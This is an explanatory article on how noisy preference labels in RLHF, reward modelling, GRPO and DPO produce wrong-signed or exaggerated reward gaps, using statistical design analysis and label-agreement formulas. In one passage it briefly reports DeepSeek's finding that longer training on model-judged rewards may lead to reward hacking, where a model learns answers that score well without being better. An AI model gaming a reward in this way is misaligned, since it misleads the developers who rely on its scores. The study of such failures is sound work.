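# How often noisy preference data gets the direction of reward differences wrong

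## Preference labels, reward gaps and training updates

Preference learning trains language models on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Developers use this method where nobody can write a test of correctness, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

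Each comparison records one judge's preference, and judges disagree. Training uses these comparisons to estimate how much better one answer is than another. The estimate can have the wrong sign, so that training favours the worse answer, or it can be much larger than the real difference. Statisticians have studied both mistakes and call the first a Type S (sign) error and the second exaggeration.

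### From a vote to a score

A judge compares two answers, A and B, to a prompt that asks how vaccines work, and chooses one. In some interfaces, the judge also rates how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale from early work at the AI developer Anthropic, which ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers reduced these ratings to binary choices before training on them. If the judge preferred A, the resulting label records only that preference. Both answers may be wrong, with A only less wrong than B.

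The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns votes into quantities. It gives every answer a reward, a number that stands for its quality. The reward gap is A's reward minus B's, and it fixes the chance that a randomly drawn judge picks A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The gap is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. A gap of zero means an even split, and a negative gap means B is the better answer. The preference margin, in the last column below, is how far the probability is from one half.

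| Reward gap | Chance that a judge prefers A | Odds for A | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.38 |

At a gap of 0.2, some 45 judges in 100 vote for the worse answer. At a gap of 2 about 12 still do.

This formula requires some fairly specific assumptions about the judges, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a fixed reward. Each judge adds a personal bias to each of the two rewards and always picks the answer with the higher total. The only randomness is in which judge is drawn. Across the population, the difference between a judge's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one. If the difference follows a standard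 normal distribution instead, the result is an older model by the psychologist Thurstone, under which a reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to 69% of the votes rather than 62%. The size of a gap therefore means little without the curve that converts it into votes, although its sign is the same under both. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

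Nobody observes the rewards, so developers fit a reward model to the votes. This is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard recipe: for every labelled pair, take the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, put that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the gap, and adjust the model until the observed votes are as probable as possible. In symbols, training minimises the average of

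−log[1 / (1 + exp(−(score of chosen − score of rejected)))]

For a single pair, if a share p of the judges picks A, the loss is lowest when the score difference equals log(p/(1−p)). With unlimited judges, this equals the true reward gap. With ten judges and a true gap of 0.5, the best-fitting gap is 0.85 if seven pick A, about 1.7 times the true one. If only four pick A, it is −0.41, which has the wrong sign. With one judge there is no best fit, because the loss keeps falling as the two scores move further apart.

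Usually, though, only one person judges each pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers get N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to score every answer separately, which takes on the order of N log N. A reward model can work with fewer because it scores answers from features of their text, which in effect pools the votes on similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward varies smoothly enough with those features, the model's scores converge on the true rewards as comparisons accumulate, up to a constant that cancels out when one reward is subtracted from another.

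The Chinese company DeepSeek built one such dataset by having an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The company averaged the judgements and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 on the judge's own scale (not in log-odds), which left 66,000 pairs. This filter removes close pairs, where a vote is least reliable. But the reward model will probably still have to score close answers later, since a model's answers to the same prompt are often similar.

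### From a score to an update

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Votes determine only the differences between rewards, so a score of 0.7 may be good or bad, depending on what else the language model might have written. The training algorithm therefore compares each score with a baseline to get the answer's advantage. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

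Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from the model's own output. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, sixteen in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and uses their mean score. Two versions are in use:

advantage = score − group mean

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The second is the original. Here are both for an invented group of four answers with a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.41:

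| Answer | Score | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | +0.6 | +1.48 |
| Second | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.49 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.23 |

Now suppose the reward model scored the second answer 0.2 too high and the others correctly. The second answer's true score is 0.5, the true group mean is 0.55, and the true advantage is −0.05, so training raises the answer's probability when it should lower it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, write that, in general, the advantage before division equals the answer's true distance from the group mean, plus the error in its own score, minus the average error in the group. The sign can flip once the errors are about as large as the true distance. An error shared by all the answers cancels out.

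Dividing by the standard deviation cannot change a sign, because the divisor is positive, but it does change how much each prompt counts. If all four scores above were a tenth as large, the gap between the first answer and the fourth would fall from 1.1 to 0.11, or from 75% of the votes to 53%, yet the last column would stay the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the division for this reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it. They worked with right-or-wrong rewards, which vary little on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so the division gives those questions extra weight. The concern is greater with reward-model scores, because scores in a group with little spread may differ mostly by error.

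*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case from training a model to recommend films. Suppose forty people answer a request, the reward for a film is the share of them who named it, and only one of the model's lists contains a film that one person named. After division, that film gets the same advantage as one that all forty named. Training with such averaged rewards diverged in one of their runs without a control on list length, but went normally on another model with the control.

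Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the DAPO variant discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Many implementations keep the divisor above a minimum, as in the formula in *OR Else* (2026), so that a nearly uniform group does not produce very large advantages. The leave-one-out method compares each answer with the mean of the others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this equals the undivided advantage times G/(G−1) for a group of G answers, so it also leaves every sign unchanged.

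Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the same Bradley-Terry formula, replacing each answer's score with the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant.

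### What the true gap is

An estimated reward gap has the wrong direction when its sign differs from that of the true gap. The true gap between two answers is the log-odds of one being preferred to the other, as measured by unlimited labels from a stated population of judges. It reflects what those judges prefer, so if most of them share a misconception, the answer that repeats it may well have the higher true reward.

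The population matters because people differ in what they want as well as in how carefully they read. Suppose nurses prefer answer A by a gap of 0.5, so that 62% of them pick it, while patients prefer B by the same gap. A pool that is three-quarters nurses picks A 56% of the time, which gives a true gap of about 0.25 in A's favour. With three-quarters patients, the true gap is the same size in B's favour, and with equal numbers it is zero. An estimate in favour of A is then right for one pool and a sign error for another, and statistics cannot determine which pool a developer ought to care about. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, lists this among the field's open questions: who labels, whether labels from paid workers carry over to end users, and whether disagreement is noise or signal. Preferences also drift over time and shift with the wording of a question, so the setting needs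 to be stated along with the population.

Li and colleagues measured noise that came from disagreement rather than mistakes. In their main dataset, from Reddit, an average of 5.3 people replied to each request for a film, and 88% of the suggested titles were each named by only one person. The standard method rewards the model's list for matching one randomly drawn person's reply, and that draw accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Each reply was a sincere and accurate record of one person's taste. It became noise only because the model was supposed to serve everyone who might make the request. Li and colleagues therefore reward a list for matching any of the replies. This removes the random draw but also changes the target, because a title that one person named now counts as much as one that everybody named.

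### Three sources of error

The first reason an estimated reward gap differs from the true one is that labels are random. A judge drawn at random from the population labels each pair, and when the true gap is 0.5, that judge prefers the worse answer 38% of the time. Collecting more votes on the same pair reduces the error, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes.

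Having too few pairs is a different problem, and repeated votes do not fix it. A thousand votes on each of ten pairs would determine those ten reward gaps almost exactly but give the reward model very little information about any other prompt. Fixing this requires a wider range of prompts and answers, so a fixed budget of labels has to be split between repeating votes and adding new pairs.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove systematic bias. Lambert names several biases that pass easily from the data into the model: a liking for longer answers, certain formatting, flattery, or whatever the opening words promise. Suppose the stated population is readers who check the content carefully, but hurried raters do the labelling, and their haste adds 0.3 to the reward of the longer answer, B. A true gap of 0.5 in favour of A then shows up as 0.2, which is too small but in the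 right direction. A true gap of 0.2 shows up as −0.1, and about 52 or 53 raters in 100 pick B. A larger dataset from the same raters only makes this wrong result look more certain. If the stated population were hurried readers, the same votes would contain no bias.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives when errors by a grader that marks answers as good or bad reverse the direction of training. The result depends on 1 minus the share of bad answers the grader passes and the share of good answers it fails. If this value is positive, GRPO moves toward good answers on average, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. A grader that errs 30% of the time on both good and bad answers has a value of 0.4. At zero, training has no average direction, and below zero, the average update favours bad answers. Random votes in the Bradley-Terry model can't cause such a reversal, because most of the population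 prefers the better answer by definition, but a bias can make the majority choose the worse one. Even with a decent grader, a single update can go in the wrong direction because it uses only a handful of answers.

DeepSeek's procedure addresses both random error and bias. Judging each pair four times reduces the randomness, and the 66,000 pairs provide coverage. To limit bias, Guo and colleagues showed the two answers in random order, so that a preference for the first would not always favour the same answer, and kept the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset. Averaging does not remove a preference that DeepSeek-V3 shows in all four judgements. The team used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. They found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to give answers that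 score well without being better.

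## Calculating wrong signs and inflated sizes

A developer can calculate in advance how often random error will reverse the sign of an estimated reward gap. The calculation uses the true gap and the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 in favour of answer A and the standard error is also 0.5, roughly what 17 votes on the pair would give. The estimate has the wrong sign whenever it falls more than one standard error below the true gap, which happens 16% of the time if the errors follow a normal curve.

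Bias is outside this calculation. If it has reversed a gap, the formulas below describe how reliably the estimates point in the wrong direction.

### Design analysis

Statisticians developed the method for experiments, where researchers usually act on an estimate only if it is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, this means the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were zero, random error would produce an estimate that far from zero 5% of the time. Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison*, studied how often claims based on such estimates have the wrong sign.

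Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, turned the idea into a procedure called design analysis. The researcher assumes a true effect based on evidence from outside the study, takes the standard error from the data or the planned design, and imagines repeating the study many times. If the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal, they center on the assumed effect, and their standard deviation is the standard error. Power is the share of repetitions that give a significant result. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the size of the assumed effect.

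Let r be the assumed effect divided by the standard error, with the effect taken as positive, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then:

power = Φ(r − 1.96) + Φ(−r − 1.96)

Type S error rate = Φ(−r − 1.96) / power

In the formula for power, Φ(r − 1.96) is the chance of a significant estimate with the right sign, and Φ(−r − 1.96) is the chance of one with the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin found the exaggeration ratio by simulation, drawing 10,000 estimates and averaging the sizes of the significant ones. An exact formula follows from a proof by van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. With φ for the height of the standard normal curve, it is:

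exaggeration ratio = 1 + [φ(1.96 − r) + φ(1.96 + r) − 2r × Φ(−r − 1.96)] / (r × power)

Van Zwet and Cator also proved that this ratio always falls as power rises, which earlier researchers had seen only in simulations.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 paper by Kanazawa that used a survey of 2,972 people. Among the first-born children of the most attractive parents, 56% were girls, against 48% for the other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3. But research on other influences on the sex of babies, such as the parents' age or the season of birth, had found differences from less than 0.3 points to about 2, or as much as 3 in famines. Gelman and Carlin therefore considered 1 point a generous estimate of the true difference.

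With a standard error of 3.3 points, an estimate is significant only if it is more than 6.5 points from zero in either direction. If the true difference is 1 point, a study of this design has a 4.9% chance of a significant result in the right direction and a 1.1% chance of one in the wrong direction. About 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and their average size would be about eight times the true difference. If the true difference is 0.3 points, about 40% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and the average size of significant results would be about 25 times the true difference. Measuring a difference of 0.1 points properly would take at least a million parents.

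If Gelman and Carlin had assumed a true difference of 8 points, as Kanazawa reported, they would have calculated a power of about 68%, and the study would have looked adequate. Any significant estimate from a noisy study is large, so a power calculation that starts from one will nearly always make the study look adequate. The "post hoc" power analysis that statisticians warn against treats the study's own estimate as the truth, and Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, gives this as its difference from design analysis. Similarly, if seven out of ten judges pick answer A over answer B, the estimated gap is 0.85, but using 0.85 as the true gap in the formulas would be circular.

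Medical studies often aim for 80% power, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. At that power, only about one significant estimate in a million has the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio is 1.12. But in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) estimated from 23,747 randomised trials that the median power was 13%. At 13% power, significant estimates are on average 2.9 times the true effect.

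As power rises, wrong signs disappear much sooner than exaggeration does. The documentation for retrodesign, an R package for these calculations, cites a 2018 result by Lu and colleagues that 17% power is enough to keep the Type S error rate below 1%, but keeping the exaggeration ratio below 1.1 takes 85% power. An example in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) shows the same pattern for a true difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two groups. With 10 people in each group, power is around 10% and about 3% of significant results have the wrong sign. With 48 in each group, power is 40% and wrong signs are very rare, but significant results still average 1.58 times the true difference.

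*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applies both error rates to language processing research, using simulations that compare the accuracy of two systems on a test set. Wrong signs and exaggeration increase when the test set is small, when the systems are close in accuracy and when they seldom agree on individual items. Applying the method to reward gaps goes beyond what Gelman and Carlin considered, because training rarely involves significance tests.

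### When training uses every estimate

Ordinary preference training uses every labelled pair, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses every score. There is no threshold for an estimate to pass, so the share of wrong signs is simply

unfiltered sign error rate = Φ(−true gap / standard error)

The table compares this rate with the rate among significant estimates. The average size of all estimates comes from a formula in van Zwet and Cator. This average ignores sign, so an estimate of −0.3 counts as 0.3.

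| True gap, in standard errors | Wrong sign, all estimates | Share that is significant | Wrong sign, significant only | Average size ÷ true gap, all | Average size ÷ true gap, significant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 5.7% | 24% | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 0.9% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 32% | 0.08% | 1.04 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 52% | 0.007% | 1.01 | 1.4 |
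| 2.8 | 0.3% | 80% | 0.0001% | 1.00 | 1.1 |

At a gap of one standard error, 16% of all estimates have the wrong sign, compared with 0.9% of the significant ones. A developer who used the published Type S rates, which cover only significant results, to estimate how often signs are wrong in ordinary training would get a figure about 17 times too low. In the sex-ratio study, with an assumed difference of 1 point, 38% of all estimates would have the wrong sign, twice the 19% among significant results.

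Inflated sizes are less of a problem without a threshold. Unbiased estimates average to the true gap if their signs are kept. Estimates with the wrong sign also tend to be small. At a gap of one standard error, they average about half a standard error in the wrong direction, while those with the right sign average about 1.3 standard errors. An update proportional to the estimate will therefore usually be smaller when its direction is wrong.

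A threshold removes this protection, because an estimate with the wrong sign has to be large to pass it. Consider 1,000 pairs that all have a true gap of half a standard error. Without a threshold, 309 estimates have the wrong sign. The 5% threshold excludes 921 pairs, and 7 of the remaining 79 have the wrong sign. Each of those 7 estimates is at least 3.9 times as large as the true gap.

Some steps in training work as thresholds, such as DeepSeek's removal of close pairs. Developers may also drop pairs on which the judges disagreed, or replace a reward model only when the new one beats the old by a significant margin. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers is another kind of selection, since it favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. DAPO's rule of discarding groups whose scores are all equal is a much weaker filter, because it keeps groups whose scores differ only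 by error.

Few of these steps use a cut-off of exactly 1.96 standard errors. The formulas still work if 1.96 is replaced with the actual cut-off divided by the standard error. With a cut-off of one standard error and a true gap of half a standard error, 38% of pairs pass. Among the pairs that pass, 18% have the wrong sign, and the estimated gap, ignoring sign, averages 3.2 times the true gap. Van Zwet and Cator proved that raising the cut-off always increases the exaggeration.

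Reducing the surviving estimates to binary labels does not remove this exaggeration, because the reward model learns the size of a gap from how consistently the labels favour one answer. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs of nearly equal answers, each with a true gap of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.5. Filtering at 1.96 standard errors makes the labels more accurate, and 91% of those that remain favour the better answer. But the Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest at a gap of log(0.91/0.09), or about 2.3, which is nine times the true gap.

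### A dispute over Type S errors

*Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) summarises a preprint by Lakens and colleagues, which argues that Type S and Type M errors don't help with designing studies or interpreting results. They call the Type S error conceptually incoherent and redundant in practice. In their view, its probability is identical either to the false-positive rate of a test for direction or to the false discovery rate, the share of positive findings that are false. To teach people about inflated effect sizes, Lakens prefers p-uniform, which corrects effect sizes for selection on significance, or the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant.

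The critical effect size is easier to explain, but it doesn't show how often estimates have the wrong sign. In the sex-ratio study it is 6.5 points, so if the true difference is at most 1 point, any significant estimate must be at least 6.5 times too large. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) makes a similar calculation for a test with 6% power, where significant estimates are at least 6.65 times too large and about 20% of them have the wrong sign. The minimum exaggeration factor stays above 1 until power reaches about 50%.

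The charge of redundancy is partly right. Whatever the true effect, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result with the wrong sign at most 2.5% of the time, and at a gap of half a standard error it does so only 0.7% of the time. The 8.8% in the table comes from dividing that 0.7% by the power. It is similar to a false discovery rate, but a false discovery rate normally covers a collection of effects, and the 8.8% holds for one assumed gap. A developer has to assume a gap to calculate the figure, because the significance level alone doesn't determine it.

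Lakens was also surprised that Gelman had said that the errors have mainly rhetorical value and that he would not typically use them himself. In a reply below Lakens's post, Gelman accepts that "rhetorical" was a poor choice of word and says that he still recommends using both errors regularly. He seldom uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results by significance, a reason he had also given in 2016. He also writes that he has come to see both errors as useful for estimates in general, including unfiltered ones, and that he is working on Bayesian versions with van Zwet and Więcek.

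Replication Index's *Gelman’s Type-S Error* (2026) argues that Gelman's broader criticism of psychologists is outdated, since Cohen and others had already made it in the 1990s. This objection concerns psychology more than the arithmetic. Much of the dispute doesn't apply to training, where there is usually no significance test, because the unfiltered rate only describes how often a noisy number has the wrong sign.

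### Choosing the gap to assume

All these formulas depend on the true gap, which nobody observes, so users must assume a value for it. One common choice is the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference worth acting on. A developer might decide that a gap below 0.2, or a majority below 55%, is too small to matter.

Gelman and Carlin argue against this choice because an important effect may be far larger than any plausible one. Someone might decide that a difference in sex ratios matters only from 5 points upwards, but if the true difference is below 0.3 points, error rates calculated for 5 points don't apply to the study. Their second example is a report that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1. Polls had moved by only 7 points during that year's campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the upper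 end of what was plausible. For a true difference of 2 points, the study has 6% power, 24% of significant results have the wrong sign, and the exaggeration is 9.7-fold. When the evidence is thin, they recommend trying a range of effects.

The argument for using the smallest effect of interest comes from study planning. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) follow Stephen Senn in saying that a sample size should be based on the effect one would not want to miss, since the true effect is never known. On that view, low power in finished studies may only mean that treatments often work less well than people hoped.

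Both positions are reasonable, since planning a dataset and predicting its errors are separate tasks. Suppose a developer wants to get gaps of 0.5 right and collects enough votes for a standard error of 0.25. Then 2.3% of the estimates for those gaps have the wrong sign, which may be acceptable. But if most pairs in the dataset have a true gap of 0.1, about 34% of their estimates have the wrong sign. The training algorithm will still use those pairs, even if the developer has decided not to care about them.

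A real dataset contains gaps of many sizes, so it makes sense to replace the single assumed gap with a distribution. The simplest is a normal curve centred on zero, because which answer gets the label A is arbitrary. If the standard deviation of the true gaps is τ and every estimate has the same standard error, the share of all estimates with the wrong sign is

arctan(standard error / τ) / π

with the angle in radians. When the standard error equals τ, a quarter of the estimates have the wrong sign. If the true gaps are typically twice as large as the standard error, 15% do, and if they are half as large, 35% do.

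Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek estimated such a distribution, with a more flexible shape, for about 180,000 studies in 16 collections from fields such as medicine, economics and psychology. They adjusted for journals' tendency to publish significant results. Depending on the collection, 72% to 89% of all estimates had the right sign, as did 96% to almost 100% of significant ones. In a large collection of medical trials, the figures were 77% for all estimates and 97% for significant ones.

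They also estimated that repeating a study that had only just reached significance would give a significant result in the same direction only 30% to 44% of the time, even though the original sign was usually right. Likewise, if a second round of labelling fails to confirm a clear preference, the first round may still have had the right direction. The percentages do not apply to preference data, because researchers generally try to make a study large enough to have a fair chance of significance, whereas a typical preference pair gets one vote.

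With a distribution of true gaps, a developer can also estimate how likely a particular estimate is to have the wrong sign. The table's percentages don't give this probability, because they start from a known true gap. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) gives the example of a published estimate that was 2.22 standard errors from zero. The probability that its sign is right is at least 90.7% when the calculation accounts for how large effects usually are. The normal curve alone would give 98.7%, which is right only if every size of effect is equally likely beforehand. Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, notes that people make this assumption whenever they treat a 95% interval that excludes zero as strong evidence about the sign.

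For a vote of seven to three, the estimated gap is 0.85 and the standard error is about 0.69. If true gaps in the dataset have a standard deviation of 0.7, the chance that B is really the better answer is about 19%, rather than the 11% that the estimate suggests by itself. The best guess at the size of the gap is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

or 0.43, about half the raw estimate. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. Van Zwet and Cator show that it largely removes exaggeration among big estimates, provided that the assumed distribution is correct, and van Zwet, Schwab and Senn found that it essentially did so in their medical trials.

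Shrinking an estimate towards zero cannot correct its sign. If only four of the ten judges pick A, the raw estimate of −0.41 becomes about −0.22, and an update based on the shrunken estimate will still favour B, though less strongly. Shrinkage also depends on a good estimate of how much true gaps vary. The overview *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen distribution can leave much of the exaggeration in place, or increase it if the distribution favours high values.

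### What a wrong sign costs

The sign error rate counts every mistake equally, but favouring the worse of two nearly equal answers does little damage. If a developer picks the answer with the higher estimated reward, a wrong choice loses the true gap between them. The expected loss on a pair is therefore

expected loss = true gap × Φ(−true gap / standard error)

The expected loss from getting the sign wrong is small for near-ties, because the rewards are almost equal, and small for wide gaps, because the sign is hardly ever wrong. It is largest at a gap of about 0.75 standard errors.

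| True gap, in standard errors | Wrong sign | Expected loss, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05 |

A gap of 0.1 standard errors produces twenty times as many wrong signs as a gap of 2, but the expected loss is about the same. The maximum expected loss of 0.17 standard errors also limits the average loss in any dataset with a given standard error. If the standard error is 0.5, the average loss from random error is at most about 0.085 of reward per pair, whatever the true gaps are.

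The total loss from near-ties depends on how many there are. Suppose true gaps of every size are equally common, over a range much wider than the standard error. Half of the wrong signs then come from gaps below half a standard error, but those gaps account for less than a fifth of the loss. Gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 standard errors account for almost 60% of it. Halving the standard error halves the number of wrong signs and cuts the loss to a quarter, since the remaining mistakes are also smaller. A developer who tracks only the share of wrong signs will therefore underestimate the benefit of better data, and may collect too many labels for pairs that are almost equal.

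The expected loss is a fair measure of harm only if small reward gaps produce small training updates. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a mistake about two nearly equal answers can produce a large update even though it adds little to the expected loss. The loss also depends on the judges' preferences, which define the true reward. If most judges overlook a wrong drug dose, the true reward gap between a safe answer and a dangerous one may be close to zero, and the formula will assign only a small loss to choosing the dangerous one.

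## Measuring label noise and the size of true gaps

To predict how often labels get the direction wrong, developers need to know how large the true reward gaps usually are and how noisy the labels are. They can estimate both by having some pairs judged more than once. When two people judge the same pair independently, their rate of agreement shows how far opinion usually is from an even split. Having the same person judge a pair twice shows how much of the noise comes from inconsistency within judges rather than disagreement between them.

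### Why one label per pair is not enough

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs with one label each, and the answers appear in random order. About half the labels will favour the answer on the left, whether every pair is a near-tie or every pair has an obvious winner. Because each pair has only one label, counting the labels can't show how often judges disagree.

A reward model trained on the labels doesn't separate careless labelling from small true gaps, because both affect its predictions in the same way. If a random share f of the labels are flipped, every preference margin is multiplied by 1 − 2f. With 30% of labels flipped, a pair that splits people 75 to 25 gets labels that split 60 to 40, as would a closer pair with accurate labels.

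Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, deliberately flipped labels in four public datasets. With 30% flipped, their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. They moved faster for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, than for some of the others, and Shen and colleagues suggest that its labels may have been noisier to begin with. Smaller reward gaps between the paired answers would explain the result equally well. Shen and colleagues also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another of the four datasets.

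Repeating a small part of the labelling is enough to measure label noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summarising Reddit posts, most comparisons had only one labeller, but 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool.

### Collecting repeated labels

The developer should draw the pairs for repeated labelling at random from those it plans to train on, before any filter removes the hard ones. Each pair goes to at least two people, and preferably four, drawn at random from the stated population of judges. They have to work alone, because discussion can raise agreement. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

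Some of the judges then label the same pairs again a few days later, with the answers in reverse order and without seeing their earlier choices. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses this design to rate how similar two answers are. It also includes catch items, where the two answers are identical. Annotators gave the top similarity score in all 16 catch judgements in the first round and 15 of 16 in the second, so they were evidently paying attention. In a preference study, an attentive judge should call two identical answers a tie.

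The labelling form should offer a tie and at least two strengths of preference, and the dataset should keep these answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left out the weakest preferences.

The dataset should also record who gave each label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) explains that without identities, infinitely many combinations of individual preferences fit the same vote shares. If 60% of people prefer the first answer in each of two pairs, the share who prefer it in both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

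### From agreement to margins

Let m be the preference margin of a pair, so that a randomly drawn judge picks A with probability 1/2 + m. Two independent judges both pick A with probability (1/2 + m)² and both pick B with probability (1/2 − m)². These add up to 1/2 + 2m², the chance that the two agree. Averaged over all pairs, this gives:

agreement = 1/2 + 2 × mean squared margin

root-mean-square margin = √[(agreement − 1/2) / 2]

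At 63% agreement, the mean squared margin is 0.065 and the root-mean-square margin is about 0.25. The last column below gives τ, the standard deviation of the true gaps, again assuming they are normally distributed with mean zero.

| Agreement | Root-mean-square margin | Split, if all pairs were alike | τ, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 66 to 34 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 72 to 28 | 1.1 |
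| 63% | 0.25 | 75 to 25 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 82 to 18 | 2.0 |
| 73% | 0.34 | 84 to 16 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 89 to 11 | 3.6 |

An agreement rate is an estimate. If 1,000 pairs have two labels each and the measured rate is 63%, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 66%, and the root-mean-square margin could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.28. With only 200 pairs, the margin could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.31.

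The agreement rate is also a poor guide to how margins vary between pairs. An agreement of 63% could mean that every pair splits people 75 to 25, or that everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest. A third label per pair doesn't help. If m is the gap between a pair's majority share and 1/2, the chance that all three judges agree is 1/4 + 3m², which depends on the same average of m² as the agreement rate. With four labels, the chance of a three-to-one vote is 1/2 − 8m⁴, so about 47% of votes will be three to one in the first case and 37% in the second. A few hundred pairs are enough to tell the two cases apart.

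Reading margins directly from the votes, without the formula, overstates them. Four people voting by coin toss will split three to one or agree unanimously five times out of eight on average. Pairs that are exactly even would therefore appear to have a root-mean-square margin of 0.25.

Early RLHF papers reported fairly similar agreement rates. Labellers in the summarisation project agreed with each other 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives 72.6% for the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% for a separate group. These rates correspond to root-mean-square margins of 0.33 to 0.37.

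Bai and colleagues reported a lower figure, about 63%, from some 320 comparisons. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed at this rate, so the two labels come from different populations, and the squared margin in the formula becomes the product of the two groups' margins. The result of 0.25 describes both groups only if they have the same preferences. If they differ, at least one group has stronger preferences than that.

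These figures are old, and Bai and colleagues expected answers to become harder to rank as they improved. A developer with a new dataset should therefore measure agreement again rather than reuse an old rate.

### What shared biases and ties do to the formula

Agreement goes up when raters share a bias. If hurried raters favour the longer of two equally good answers by a gap of 1.1, about 75% of them choose it, two raters agree 63% of the time, and the formula gives a margin of 0.25 when the true margin is zero. Bai and colleagues saw something similar. Their crowdworkers, whom they did not expect to check facts, often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. To detect such a bias, a developer needs some labels from people who check the answers.

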